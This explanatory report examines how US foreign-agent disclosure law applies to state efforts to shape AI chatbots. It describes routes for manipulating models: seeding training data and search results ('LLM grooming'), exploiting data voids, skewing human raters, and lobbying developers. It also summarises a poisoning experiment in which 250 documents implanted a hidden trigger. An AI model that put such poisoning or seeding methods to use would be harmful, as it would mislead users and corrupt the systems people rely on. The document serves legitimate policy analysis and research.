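# Foreign influence disclosure law and efforts to shape AI training data and developers

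## How disclosure law works and how outsiders can influence an AI model

Foreign influence disclosure laws require people who work for foreign governments or other foreign clients to disclose that work publicly, but do not ban it. The best known is the US Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 (FARA), which requires agents of foreign clients to register with the Department of Justice, file copies of the material they distribute, and label it. The US Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 (LDA) requires paid lobbyists of Congress and the executive branch to register, whether their clients are foreign or American.

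Congress wrote both laws before chatbots became a common source of information. A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI model that has learned from a vast amount of text, much of it from the web. Many chatbots also search the web before they answer. Some governments and their contractors now publish web material so that AI systems will learn from it or cite it, a practice critics call "LLM grooming". A government can also ask for a change directly from the developer, meaning the company or group that trains a model or runs a chatbot built on one. Whether disclosure law covers these efforts depends partly on the wording of the statutes and partly on how text and requests affect a model.

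### Disclosure in place of prohibition

Disclosure law rests on the idea that people can judge a message better once they know who paid for it. The House Judiciary Committee stated in its 1937 report on the FARA bill that foreign propaganda "is not prohibited under the proposed bill" (quoted in Barry, 2026, *The Foreign Agents Registration Act*). The committee wanted the public to see who promoted and financed the material. It also expected publicity to deter propagandists, since they usually preferred to operate in secret.

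Justice Hugo Black made the fullest case for labelling in his dissent in *Viereck v. United States* (1943). The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a paid German propagandist because it read the 1938 Act as requiring him to report only what he did as Germany's agent, not the similar propaganda he put out on his own account. Black thought such a law served free speech. He wrote that the Act relied on an adequately informed public to tell true from false, and that labels would keep readers from assuming that a text came "from a disinterested source". In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), the Court upheld the lobbying statute then in force on related grounds. Congress had not restricted lobbying itself and required people to report only "who is being hired, who is putting up the money, and how much". The Court also read that statute narrowly, so that it covered direct communication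 with members of Congress but not campaigns aimed at the general public.

The argument for disclosure assumes that people forming an opinion learn where their information came from, but an intermediary can leave that out. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Foreign Agents Registration Act Amendments* (1965) records numerous cases in which foreign agents had placed material in the American press without readers learning its source. The committee thought the public had a right to know, but it saw no workable legislative remedy and left the problem to media executives. Chatbots raise a similar problem because they compose new text from many pages, and a disclosure label on one of those pages may not appear in the answer.

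### FARA and the LDA

FARA came out of a House investigation into Nazi propaganda. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA)* (2026), a special committee under Representative John McCormack looked into, among other things, the work of Ivy Lee, a public relations adviser. Lee had advised members of the German government on speeches for American audiences and was paid through a Swiss firm controlled by the German dye industry. The committee recommended that such agents register and name their employers, and President Franklin Roosevelt signed FARA in June 1938. Amendments in 1942 moved responsibility for the law from the State Department to the Justice Department and required agents to label their propaganda and send copies to the government. Enforcement largely lapsed after the war. Interest revived in the early 1960s, when foreign governments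 lobbied Congress hard over US sugar import quotas, and in 1966 Congress rewrote the Act with lobbyists in mind. Senator J. William Fulbright told his colleagues that "the trench coat has been replaced by the gray flannel suit." The 1966 text introduced the term "political activities", which covers acts meant to influence US officials, or any section of the US public, on policy or on a foreign government's interests. In 1995 Congress replaced the phrase "political propaganda" with "informational materials".

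The turn towards lobbying left the older rules in place. An agent who distributes informational materials must file them and add a conspicuous statement naming the agent and the foreign principal. A foreign principal is the foreign government, party, company or person for whom the agent acts. According to the Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions*, someone becomes an agent by acting at a foreign principal's order or request, or under its direction or control, and by doing one of several listed activities within the United States, including political activities, public relations work and representing the principal before US officials. The department's summary of the law's purpose, in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2025), gives equal place to influence on public opinion and influence on government action. The law could therefore in principle apply to a website as well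 as to a meeting on Capitol Hill.

The LDA has a narrower purpose. Congress's findings in the statute concern paid lobbyists who try to influence federal decision-making. The law's central concept is the "lobbying contact", which the U.S. Code defines as a spoken, written or electronic communication to a covered official on a client's behalf. Covered officials include the President and Vice President, staff of the Executive Office of the President, senior political appointees, generals and admirals, members of Congress and congressional staff. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), a lobbyist is someone who is paid, makes more than one lobbying contact for a client, and spends at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying over some three-month period. A lobbying firm need not register for a client whose lobbying work brings in $3,500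 or less a quarter, and an organisation with its own lobbyists need not register if it spends $16,000 or less a quarter on lobbying.

Both statutes can apply to a lobbyist with a foreign client. The Department of Justice explains that someone who has properly registered under the LDA need not register under FARA, unless a foreign government or political party is the principal beneficiary of the work. A lobbyist for a foreign carmaker can therefore usually file under the LDA, but a lobbyist for a foreign ministry cannot use the exemption. The difference matters to lobbyists because, as Barry notes, FARA's requirements are more demanding.

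### Four routes into a model

An outsider can affect a chatbot's answers through the text its model learns from, the pages it looks up, the people who grade its answers, or the developer's staff.

Training data is the text and other material from which a model learns before release. During training, software repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the model better at predicting what comes next in a text. The finished model holds weights shaped by all the training pages together, rather than a searchable library of those pages. A claim that recurs across many pages generally shapes the weights more than one that appears once.

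Much of this text comes from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages that a US nonprofit of the same name has built since 2008. The nonprofit publishes a new crawl about once a month, typically of more than two billion pages, and the archive now exceeds ten petabytes. Filtered Common Crawl data made up over 80 percent of the training text for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. A Mozilla Foundation study (2024) found that at least 64 percent of 47 language models from 2019 to 2023 were trained on filtered versions of the archive.

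A page has to pass several stages before it can influence a model in this way. First, the crawler must visit it. Common Crawl's archive covers only a fraction of the web, which its main crawl engineer described to the Mozilla Foundation as "very, very small". Its software prioritizes sites that are closely linked to the core of the web, so an isolated new site is at a disadvantage and anyone running a campaign has a reason to collect links. The site must also admit the crawler, which follows robots.txt, the standard file in which owners list what automated visitors may fetch. A publisher who wants models to learn from its pages has good reason to allow this, though a newspaper may prefer to keep crawlers out and sell its text. Developers or other groups then filter the raw crawl for quality and may remove pages that look like spam.

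Outsiders can influence a chatbot's answers faster through retrieval than through training. In retrieval, the chatbot searches for web pages when it answers a question. The system turns the user's question into a search, fetches some of the results and passes their text to the model along with the question. The model then writes an answer, often with links. A page can therefore affect answers within hours of being published, without the model being trained on it.

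When a chatbot searches the web for a subject that thousands of reliable pages cover, a few planted pages have to compete with them. The danger is greater in a data void, a subject with so few reliable pages that the search finds mostly partisan ones. Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, credits the term to Microsoft researchers and gives an example. After a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih in January 2025, Russian state media reported the death of a Danish F-16 instructor, "Jepp Hansen". Denmark's military said it had no such instructor. Almost nothing else on the web matched the name except traces of an obscure nineteenth-century immigrant to America, and several chatbots repeated the story as fact. By contrast, when asked about the massacre at Bucha, which news organisations had covered heavily in many languages, nine of the ten leading chatbots correctly attributed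 it to Russian forces.

A third way to influence a model is through the further training it receives after learning from its initial training data. In this stage, people write sample answers, correct the model's drafts or choose the better of two replies, and software adjusts the model's weights towards the answers people preferred. Some developers also use ratings from ordinary users. An outsider could in principle tilt the result by placing sympathetic raters on such a project, organising users to mark down answers critical of a government, or influencing the written instructions that raters follow. This is harder than publishing a website, because the outsider needs access to the people doing the work or enough coordinated users to matter among millions. It is also harder to detect from outside, since developers do not usually publish individual ratings.

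The last route is to ask the developer directly. A government, or someone working for it, can request that a chatbot describe a territory differently, that its search favour an official source, or that the next round of training include a set of documents. The request may be a justified correction of an error. If the developer agrees, that one decision can change the answers every user receives, and it may leave no web page or other public trace.

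### What lasts and what blocking a site can undo

A developer that finds a hostile site in its chatbot's search results can block it, which stops the site's pages from feeding into answers by that route, but the block covers only that address. Sadeghi reports that by May 2025 some chatbots had stopped citing a Russian network of sites that had drawn attention earlier that year, yet they still repeated Russian false claims and cited other unreliable sites for them. The network kept adding domains and mostly republished other outlets' material. Sadeghi works for NewsGuard, which sells developers a feed of false claims and of the sites that spread them, so a finding that simple blocking falls short suits her employer's business. The point does not depend on NewsGuard's tests, though, because copying a text to a new address costs almost nothing.

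Blocking does less about training data. Blocking a site does not change a model that has already learned from its pages, because the developer cannot remove one site's contribution from the weights. The developer can train the model further to correct a particular error, or leave the site out when it builds the next model. A campaign's text can also remain available after its websites are gone. Common Crawl describes its raw files as "immutable once written", so a page that its owner deletes in March remains in the February crawl, where any developer may download it years later. The text's influence is still not permanent, since developers replace their models and can improve their filters, but somebody has to know about the pages to remove them.

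Skewed ratings also change the model's weights, so blocking a website can't undo their effect. Correcting it takes new ratings and more training. The effect can spread further than a false claim on a web page, because a model that has learned to soften criticism of one government may do so on questions no rater saw.

How long a granted request lasts depends on what the developer changed. The developer can remove an extra instruction to the chatbot, or an entry on a list of preferred sources, within minutes of deciding to. A change to training data or to the raters' instructions persists like any other training effect. Blocking a source can also be the favour a government seeks, if that source criticises it.

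### Five test cases

Disclosure rules tend to depend on a few facts: who directs or funds the work, where it takes place, whom it is meant to influence, and whether it produces anything that an agent could file or label. The simplified cases below vary those facts.

1. The paid publisher. A foreign ministry pays a firm in the United States to run websites about a policy dispute. The firm writes the pages for chatbots to find and cite, and every site carries a label naming the firm and the ministry. The contract of the US firm Clock Tower X is a real arrangement of roughly this type.

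2. The offshore network. An organisation abroad runs a large group of sites that repeat a government's claims in many languages, as the Moscow-based Pravda network does. Nobody who works on the sites is in the United States, although Americans use the chatbots that draw on them. The sites carry no label.

3. The embassy request. Accredited diplomats in Washington write to a developer, object to the way its chatbot describes a border dispute and ask for a different answer. They write in their own government's name, and no money changes hands.

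4. The private consultant. A foreign ministry hires a consultant in the United States to meet a developer's staff behind closed doors. The consultant argues that the model should treat the ministry's publications as a reliable source. Nobody at the meeting holds public office, and the consultant distributes nothing to the public.

5. The licensed broadcaster. A broadcaster that lives on a foreign state's money licenses its archive of articles and transcripts to a developer, for training, retrieval or both. Here the developer pays the foreign side. Users learn of the broadcaster's part only if the chatbot cites it, and the archive may hold decades of ordinary reporting alongside material that serves the state.

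## What state-backed content has done to chatbot answers

Researchers have looked for state-backed text in the archives from which developers take training data and in the answers of chatbots that search the web. Much of this work concerns the Pravda network, the Moscow-based group of websites behind the offshore test case above. In published tests, chatbots repeated or cited state-backed material in 5 to 70 percent of their answers, mostly because the testers set up their tests differently.

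### The Pravda network

The network started in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and by early 2025 it had about 150 sites covering 49 countries, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, put the network's 2024 output at more than 3.6 million articles. In *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem*, Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026), who all work for NewsGuard, counted 6.3 million articles for 2025, on nearly 300 active sites.

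The evidence that the Pravda network targets language models is circumstantial. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark describes a strategy but does not show who runs Pravda or why. In *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026, the Atlantic Council think tank's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) points to the sites' robots.txt files and sitemaps, which make it easy for crawlers to copy an entire site quickly. Any publisher who wants search traffic might do the same. Still, the lab considers it almost certain that the operators mean to shape language models' answers.

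DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia's volunteer contributors steadily used Pravda pages as sources. Developers commonly train models on Wikipedia, so the material can reach those models even if a crawler never visits the original site.

### State text in training data

The DFRLab's April 2026 audit is the most direct look at whether Pravda's pages reach the archives that developers use. Common Crawl held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Those 40,000 pages would be only about 0.002 percent of a single monthly crawl. The lab argues that they will still matter on subjects where Russian outlets publish a lot and others publish little. This is plausible, but the audit did not measure it.

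The lab also could not test whether any model had learned from Pravda. It used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot. The lab gave the model the opening of a known article and checked whether it continued word for word, which would suggest that the article was in its training data. But the model's knowledge cutoff is December 2023, before the network published most of its material, and newer base models of that size are rarely public.

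So the researchers tried older texts. A January 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, repeated the false story that the United States ran biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times that year, and the model reproduced it almost verbatim. Common Crawl had also archived nearly 10,000 pages during 2023 from one of the sites of Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian influence operation, but the researchers couldn't get the model to reproduce any of that text. Meta filters and deduplicates its data, which may explain the difference. However, this failure is weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on the text, because models tend to memorise text that appears many times in their training data and may still absorb the gist of the rest.

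Glassbridge is a network of Chinese public relations firms that republish state media under other names. Which of its content reached Common Crawl's archive depended largely on how the web pages happened to be built. Most of them load their text with a script, which Common Crawl's software does not run, so the archive holds those pages without their text. The firms' paid press releases are on plain pages, and the archive captured them. The model reproduced almost word for word a release from China Global Television Network (CGTN), a state broadcaster, about a documentary on the Iraq War.

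None of this shows a change in a model's answers about politics. The best evidence of such a change comes from *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, which Waight, Yang and colleagues published in *Nature* in May 2026. They studied ordinary state media, written for human readers, rather than sites like Pravda's.

The researchers began with CulturaX, an open collection of multilingual training text derived from Common Crawl, and compared its Chinese documents with news articles scripted by the Chinese authorities and articles from the Communist Party's study app, Xuexi Qiangguo. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese total, roughly 41 times the rate for Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, match rates reached 24 percent. They then gave commercial models the first half of phrases distinctive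 of state media. The models supplied the expected ending 3 to 10 percent of the time, at least as often as for ordinary web phrases, which suggests that the models had learned from the same kind of text.

The team then trained Llama-2-13b, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters, further on Chinese state-coordinated news. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80 percent of the time. Scripted news had the largest effect, followed by other state media and then general Chinese web text, so the shift did not come merely from training on more Chinese text. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, but the retrained one answered that China is a democracy.

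Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* acknowledges a weakness in the experiment. Models respond more strongly to documents added late in training, and in a commercial model's training data the same articles are scattered among trillions of words. The team therefore looked for the effect in commercial products. Nine annotators compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English without knowing which was which. For questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the government in 75.3 percent of comparisons. For other subjects they found no meaningful difference. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, models' answers in the local language also tended to be more favourable to the government where the press was less free.

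That last finding is a correlation, and people who write in a given language may differ from English writers for reasons other than censorship. But it fits well with the other findings, and Waight and colleagues got similar results when they reran the analyses on newer systems, including GPT-5.5. They found no evidence that governments had set out to influence language models. China's propaganda officials wrote for newspaper readers, and developers later collected what they had written.

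### What 250 documents can do

A third study did not concern political opinion, though it is often cited in this debate as proof that a few hundred web pages can change a model's views. Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute and published it in October 2025. The DFRLab cites it to say that 250 malicious documents can "compromise the answers" of very large models.

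The researchers tested whether a hidden trigger could make a model produce gibberish. Each poisoned document contained the opening of an ordinary text, followed by an arbitrary trigger phrase and several hundred random word fragments. They trained 72 models, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 of these documents mixed in. One hundred documents were too few, but with 250 the models reliably produced nonsense after the trigger and wrote normally without it. The number needed hardly changed with model size or the amount of clean text. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training data.

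The constant number was surprising because many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data. But the result doesn't show that 250 articles can change a model's answers about Crimea, since a claim about Crimea competes with many pages that contradict it, while an arbitrary trigger has little competition in the training data. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour, and that earlier work found such behaviour harder to induce. The Llama model in the DFRLab's audit is about thirty times the size of the largest one in this experiment. Waight and colleagues' 6,400 documents are a better guide to political slant, but even that number comes from a model trained on the articles last.

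### Seeding and data voids

The evidence on retrieval is easier to gather, because anyone can ask a chatbot a question and look at its sources. NewsGuard set off the public debate in March 2025 with *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), which tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories from the Pravda network and reported that they repeated the false claims 33 percent of the time. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that the chatbots repeated the claim in 33.5 percent of cases, debunked it in 48.2 percent and gave no clear verdict in 18.2 percent. People still quote the 33 percent figure, although it is out of date because developers have since replaced the models tested.

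The sharpest reply, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, appeared later that year in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. It objected that NewsGuard had not published its full set of questions, had chosen obscure ones designed to slip past safety filters, and had lumped together claims that chatbots endorsed with claims they flagged as false. The last objection is hard to sustain, because NewsGuard's published breakdown counts debunked claims separately. The paper's own test, run on April 22, 2025, put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok from Manchester and Bern, four times each in both places. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 percent) supported the false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8 percent), and only four of those used the link to back up a falsehood.

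The researchers' argument rested mainly on which questions produced Pravda links. Three of the 13 questions concerned well-known Russian claims that major news organisations had debunked, and these produced none. Of the 34 links, 14 came from questions borrowed from NewsGuard and 20 from questions that closely matched niche Pravda stories, such as ones about laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. The researchers concluded that data voids, rather than deliberate "grooming", explained the results, because successful grooming should produce Pravda links across all kinds of questions.

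That inference is too strong, because the same pattern would appear whether or not the planting was deliberate. Even if a network plants pages on every subject, chatbots will still draw on the Associated Press for a famous massacre and on the network for a village nobody else has written about. Riddle, an online publication on Russian affairs, similarly argues that the findings don't contradict NewsGuard's. A void is a gap in what the web covers, and someone can exploit it by seeding pages. The researchers note that someone may also create a void on purpose. The invented Danish flight instructor was such a case. Sadeghi, writing in Lawfare, also distinguishes false stories that reach search results after circulating widely from attempts to corrupt the systems directly.

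The reply is more convincing about the scale of the effect. Its evidence suggests that state-backed content affects a chatbot's answer only when a user asks a specific question about a poorly covered subject and the chatbot's safeguards fail. The reply provides little evidence about training data because the chatbots were searching the web, and the researchers call it preliminary.

A test from October 2026 used questions commissioned by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a group that rates news sites, on subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 repeated a false or contested claim in 70 percent of 128 answers, and Mistral Large, a model from the French developer Mistral, did so in 71 percent of another 128. Claude flagged or contradicted the claims in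 60 percent of the answers that repeated one, compared with 20 percent for Mistral.

One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. GDI says it had not. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it could find no independent confirmation. Mistral's eight answers ranged from finding no evidence for the capture to stating it as fact, so whether a reader learned where the claim came from depended partly on chance.

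GDI also tested a remedy by giving Claude's search a list of 191 sites to exclude. Sites on the list appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without it, and for only one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim changed little, with ten in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to say much more, but the result is consistent with what happened at Microsoft. The Decoder reports that after Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025, it began citing the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform. European sanctions have not stopped chatbots from citing sanctioned outlets either. Nilsson-Julien (2026), a Euronews journalist, reported in July that researchers had found Gemini and other models citing an outlet under EU sanctions.

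### The Talarico video

News also creates data voids, because nobody has rebutted a false story in the first hours after it appears. On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, an account on X posted a video, probably AI-generated, that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people saw the video within a day, before X suspended the account. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, and other researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group that specialises in fake whistleblowers. MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) describes how similar videos about two Democratic Senate candidates misused the names and photographs of real people.

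Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US intelligence community's centre on foreign influence, examined the chatbots' role in *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations. The morning after the video appeared, NewsGuard found Gemini, Copilot and Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, repeating the false claim. AI Overview cited pages that did not mention the matter. Google and Microsoft had announced election safeguards in September.

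Brandt thinks it is unclear whether Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots or merely benefited from them, though the motive made no difference to a voter who asked a chatbot that morning. The group had spread a very similar accusation against Governor Tim Walz of Minnesota in the previous election cycle, and posting a video on X is an odd way to target chatbots.

### Why the rates differ so much

Much of the variation in results comes from the questions. GDI searched for subjects where chatbots were likely to fail, and NewsGuard starts from false claims already in circulation. In *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) tried to remove the tester's influence on the questions. Their software samples documented propaganda and news items, writes questions from them, and checks the answers of five prominent models for Kremlin arguments, Kremlin views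 presented without correction, and links to propaganda outlets. They found that such answers were substantially less common than earlier small studies had suggested, and particularly rare for questions that resembled ordinary searches about Ukraine.

Deliberately difficult tests look for a chatbot's weak points, while tests of everyday use measure how reliable it is overall. Both approaches are legitimate, but quoting the rate from a deliberately difficult test as if it described everyday use is misleading.

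Testers also count different things, and the biggest difference is between counting citations of a source and counting endorsements of its claims. For *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, counted citations. Its staff put about 180 questions on Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, ending each with "Cite your sources". State-aligned outlets appeared in 57 percent of the answers. FDD's own experts decided which outlets were state-aligned, and they included Al Jazeera, which Qatar's government largely funds. The chatbots linked to Al Jazeera 52 percent of the time. If both percentages have the same base, about nine in ten of the answers that cited state-aligned outlets linked to Al Jazeera. Someone who considers Al Jazeera a news organisation with a slant on some subjects would get a very different figure.

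FDD acknowledges that the answers were often more balanced than the pages they linked to, but it worries that a careful user who clicks through will find more extreme material. It explains the links by noting that many Western newspapers charge for access or block AI crawlers, while state media do neither. That would give governments an advantage in retrieval even if they had never thought about chatbots.

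NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compared chatbots with ordinary search, which the other tests mostly did not do. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard took 15 recent false narratives from Russia, China and Iran and turned each into a neutral question and a leading one. Six chatbots debunked the narrative about three-quarters of the time. They failed less often than search engines, which were counted as failing when the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries above search results did worse than either. NPR's standard for chatbots was strict, so an answer that opened by accepting the claim and added a warning six paragraphs later did not count as a debunk. Google objected that many supposed failures gave useful context and that few people ask such questions.

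| Test | Questions | What the testers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 15 false stories from the Pravda network | Claim repeated | 33% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | 13 questions, some broad and some obscure | Claim supported | 5% |
| The same test | The same | Link to a Pravda site | 8% |
| FDD, October–November 2025 | About 180 on three conflicts | Link to any state-aligned outlet | 57% |
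| NPR, July 2026 | 30 on recent false narratives | No clear debunking | About 25% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Subjects chosen as data voids | Claim repeated, with or without a warning | 70% (Claude), 71% (Mistral) |
| The same test | The same | Claim presented as true | About 20% (Claude), 34% (Mistral) |

The last row multiplies GDI's two published percentages, and it brings the most alarming result in the table much closer to the others.

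The systems also change over time. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that chatbots spread false claims in NewsGuard's tests at twice the rate of a year earlier. Developers had trained them to decline fewer questions and connected them to the web, so a chatbot that once refused to discuss a breaking story now looked it up. Results also differ between products. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* describes an Estonian benchmark that put 75 questions in three languages to 60 models. Claude models took the top places, and Mistral's finished in the bottom third. (A Claude model did the grading, though disinformation specialists validated it.) Lin and Blachez (2026) found in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* that chatbots repeated pro-China falsehoods more often in Mandarin (33 percent of the time)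 than in English (24 percent).

In May 2026, Marchl and colleagues reported that Claude repeated 15 percent of pro-Kremlin falsehoods when they asked about them as typical users would, and that it cited Russian state-affiliated media each time it did so. They called this a sharp increase because the rate of such citations had been 4 percent in earlier audits. The 15 percent was three answers out of twenty. If the twenty answers were independent, the usual 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 3 to 38 percent, so the rise may be real, but the sample is too small to establish it.

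### Whether disclosure has to wait for proof of effect

The harm best supported by this evidence is narrow. Chatbots that search the web sometimes repeat a state's false claim as fact, mostly on obscure or very recent subjects, and sometimes omit its source. The missing source is the part relevant to disclosure law. *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes Waight and colleagues, who write that the process "severs information and opinion from their source".

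There is good evidence that Chinese state media has affected chatbots through their training data, but disclosure law could do little about it, because Beijing's editors were writing for a domestic audience, with no American agent and apparently no thought of language models. There are strong signs that Pravda intends to influence models, but no one has yet shown that its pages changed a model's weights. These studies also examined only chatbots' answers, so they didn't measure how many people believed the answers or voted differently because of them.

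A ban on such publishing would need better evidence than this, but a disclosure duty does not require proof of influence. FARA's definition of political activities depends on what the agent intends, so an agent whose leaflets persuade nobody must still file and label them. Readers have an interest in knowing who paid for a message whether or not it works. Waiting for proof of effect would also delay disclosure. Researchers could not test Llama for Pravda's text because the model's training data ended too early, and by the time a suitable model is public, developers may have trained several others on the pages.

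Disclosure would also improve the evidence. The argument between seeding and data voids is partly about purpose, which researchers can't determine from a chatbot's answers but can learn from a contract. If a ministry paid a firm to write pages for chatbots to find, a public filing would give researchers the sites, dates and budget, and they could compare chatbot answers from before and after the pages were published.

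Evidence of how much state-backed content affects chatbot answers still matters for deciding how strict the duty should be. If chatbots already handle foreign propaganda better than search engines do, as NPR found, it is hard to justify much stricter rules for web pages than for other media. A duty that depends on intent also invites disputes about what someone intended. Storm-1516 might say, perhaps truthfully, that it made the Talarico video for people on X. Payment is easier to prove because it leaves invoices and bank records, although investigators can only demand those from someone within their jurisdiction.

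## Who must register in the United States for web content aimed at AI models

The Foreign Agents Registration Act applies to anyone who does certain kinds of work within the United States at the request or under the control of a foreign principal. A US firm that runs websites for a foreign ministry meets this test even if it expects only crawlers to read the pages. The act usually does not cover an operation run entirely from abroad.

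### Foreign principals and their requests

The statute, reproduced in the Justice Department's *FARA Index and Act*, defines foreign principals broadly enough to include almost anyone outside the United States, such as a private businessman in Cyprus. A Delaware company whose main offices are in Moscow probably counts too, because the exception for American companies covers only those whose principal place of business is also in the United States.

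The relationship between agent and principal can be loose. An agent may be under the foreign principal's direction or control, but acting on its order or even its request is enough. Read literally, "request", the weakest of these terms, would cover an American who reposts an article because a foreign minister asked the whole world to share it.

The leading case on the meaning of "request" in FARA is *Attorney General v. Irish Northern Aid Committee* (1982). The committee, a New York group that raised money for Northern Ireland, had registered as the agent of a body in Belfast, but the government wanted it to name the Irish Republican Army as its principal. The federal appeals court in New York sided with the government. As the Justice Department recounts in the Federal Register, the court held that agency is broader under FARA than in ordinary law, which focuses on control because an agent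 can create legal obligations for the principal. Because FARA exists to inform the public, the court considered whether registration ought to reveal the relationship. It also limited "request", placing it somewhere between a command and a plea. A general appeal to sympathisers doesn't make everyone who responds an agent, but asking a particular person to do a particular task may.

A firm that publishes a list of claims at the request of a foreign government ministry can be the ministry's agent even if it isn't paid, but a blogger who repeats the same claims unprompted is not. Most professional work on web content involves a contract, which makes the relationship easier to prove, and a firm can't avoid registering by calling the contract an ordinary sale. In *RM Broadcasting v. Department of Justice* (2019), a Florida company that bought radio airtime and resold it to a Russian state media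 group argued that it was only a commercial dealer. A federal judge ruled that it had to register.

Subcontractors can be agents too. The definition covers people who act for an intermediary if a foreign principal directs or mostly finances "any of" the intermediary's activities. Suppose a ministry hires an advertising agency in Paris, which hires a web firm in Texas. The Texas firm can be an agent even if it has never spoken to the ministry. Read literally, the clause applies even when the foreign money supports an unrelated part of the intermediary's business. An American Bar Association task force wanted the Justice Department to count only foreign direction or majority funding of the activities in question. The department did not adopt this in its proposed rule of January 2025, and said that whether someone is an agent depends too heavily on the facts for a regulation to define.

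### Which kinds of work count

An agent must register only for work on the statute's list. Two entries on the list matter most for websites.

One is "political activities", which covers anything a person "believes will", or intends to, "in any way influence" US officials or "any section of the public within the United States" on policy or on the interests of a foreign government or party. Belief is enough without intent, so an agent whose main audience is German still engages in political activities if he believes his pages will also influence Americans.

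The other is work as a "publicity agent", defined as anyone who engages "directly or indirectly in the publication or dissemination" of information "of any kind". The definition doesn't specify an audience or subject. It lists books, newspapers, advertising and broadcasts, and ends with "or otherwise", so it easily covers a website.

The list also includes roles that involve no publishing. A "public-relations counsel" is someone who informs, advises or represents a principal in public relations matters that involve its political or public interests. An "information-service employee" supplies facts about conditions in a foreign country. This could include someone who prepares well-organized data about a foreign country for AI systems to read.

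### Text written for a crawler

Crawlers and language models are software and do not belong to "any section of the public". Whether a page written for them can be a political activity therefore depends on whether influence through a model counts as influence on the people who use it.

There is a strong case that a firm writing web pages for chatbots is trying to influence the people who use them. A press agent who sends a release to a newspaper hopes to influence its readers, not just its editor. When the Senate Foreign Relations Committee worried in 1965 about foreign agents planting stories in the American press, it assumed that readers were the target. Similarly, the firm wants to influence a model only as a way to reach its users. If the chatbot searches the web, there are few steps between the firm's page and the user. Brandt argues in her article for the Council on Foreign Relations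 that a chatbot can give an influence operation more credibility than a social media post could.

A defendant could respond that the link is too remote. The crawler may skip the page, the developer may filter it out, and thousands of other pages may outweigh it. Even if the model learns from the page, the developer's system generates the wording of the final answer, in response to a question the agent never saw. With a press release, by contrast, an editor chooses to print it. FARA also carries criminal penalties, and courts tend to resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The Supreme Court read FARA narrowly in *Viereck*. In *Harriss* it confined the old lobbying law to direct contact with members of Congress, although that law's text referred to influencing legislation "directly or indirectly".

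The statute's wording favours the first argument. The phrase "in any way" leaves little room to require that influence be direct. Because the definition depends on belief or intent, a page still counts even if the developer's filters remove it. *Harriss* is a weaker precedent than it looks. The lobbying law was aimed at pressure on Congress, so the Court could exclude campaigns directed at the public and still preserve the law's main purpose, whereas FARA names the public as a separate target.

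The argument that any influence is too remote is stronger for training data than for retrieval. An agent who adds a few hundred pages to an archive of billions might honestly doubt that any American will notice the difference. That would be harder to claim if he had sold the work to his client by promising results. People in the business expect an effect. Rob Flaherty, deputy manager of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, told NOTUS that language models would be "more politically influential than your most AI-skeptical friend thinks", though less than enthusiasts expect.

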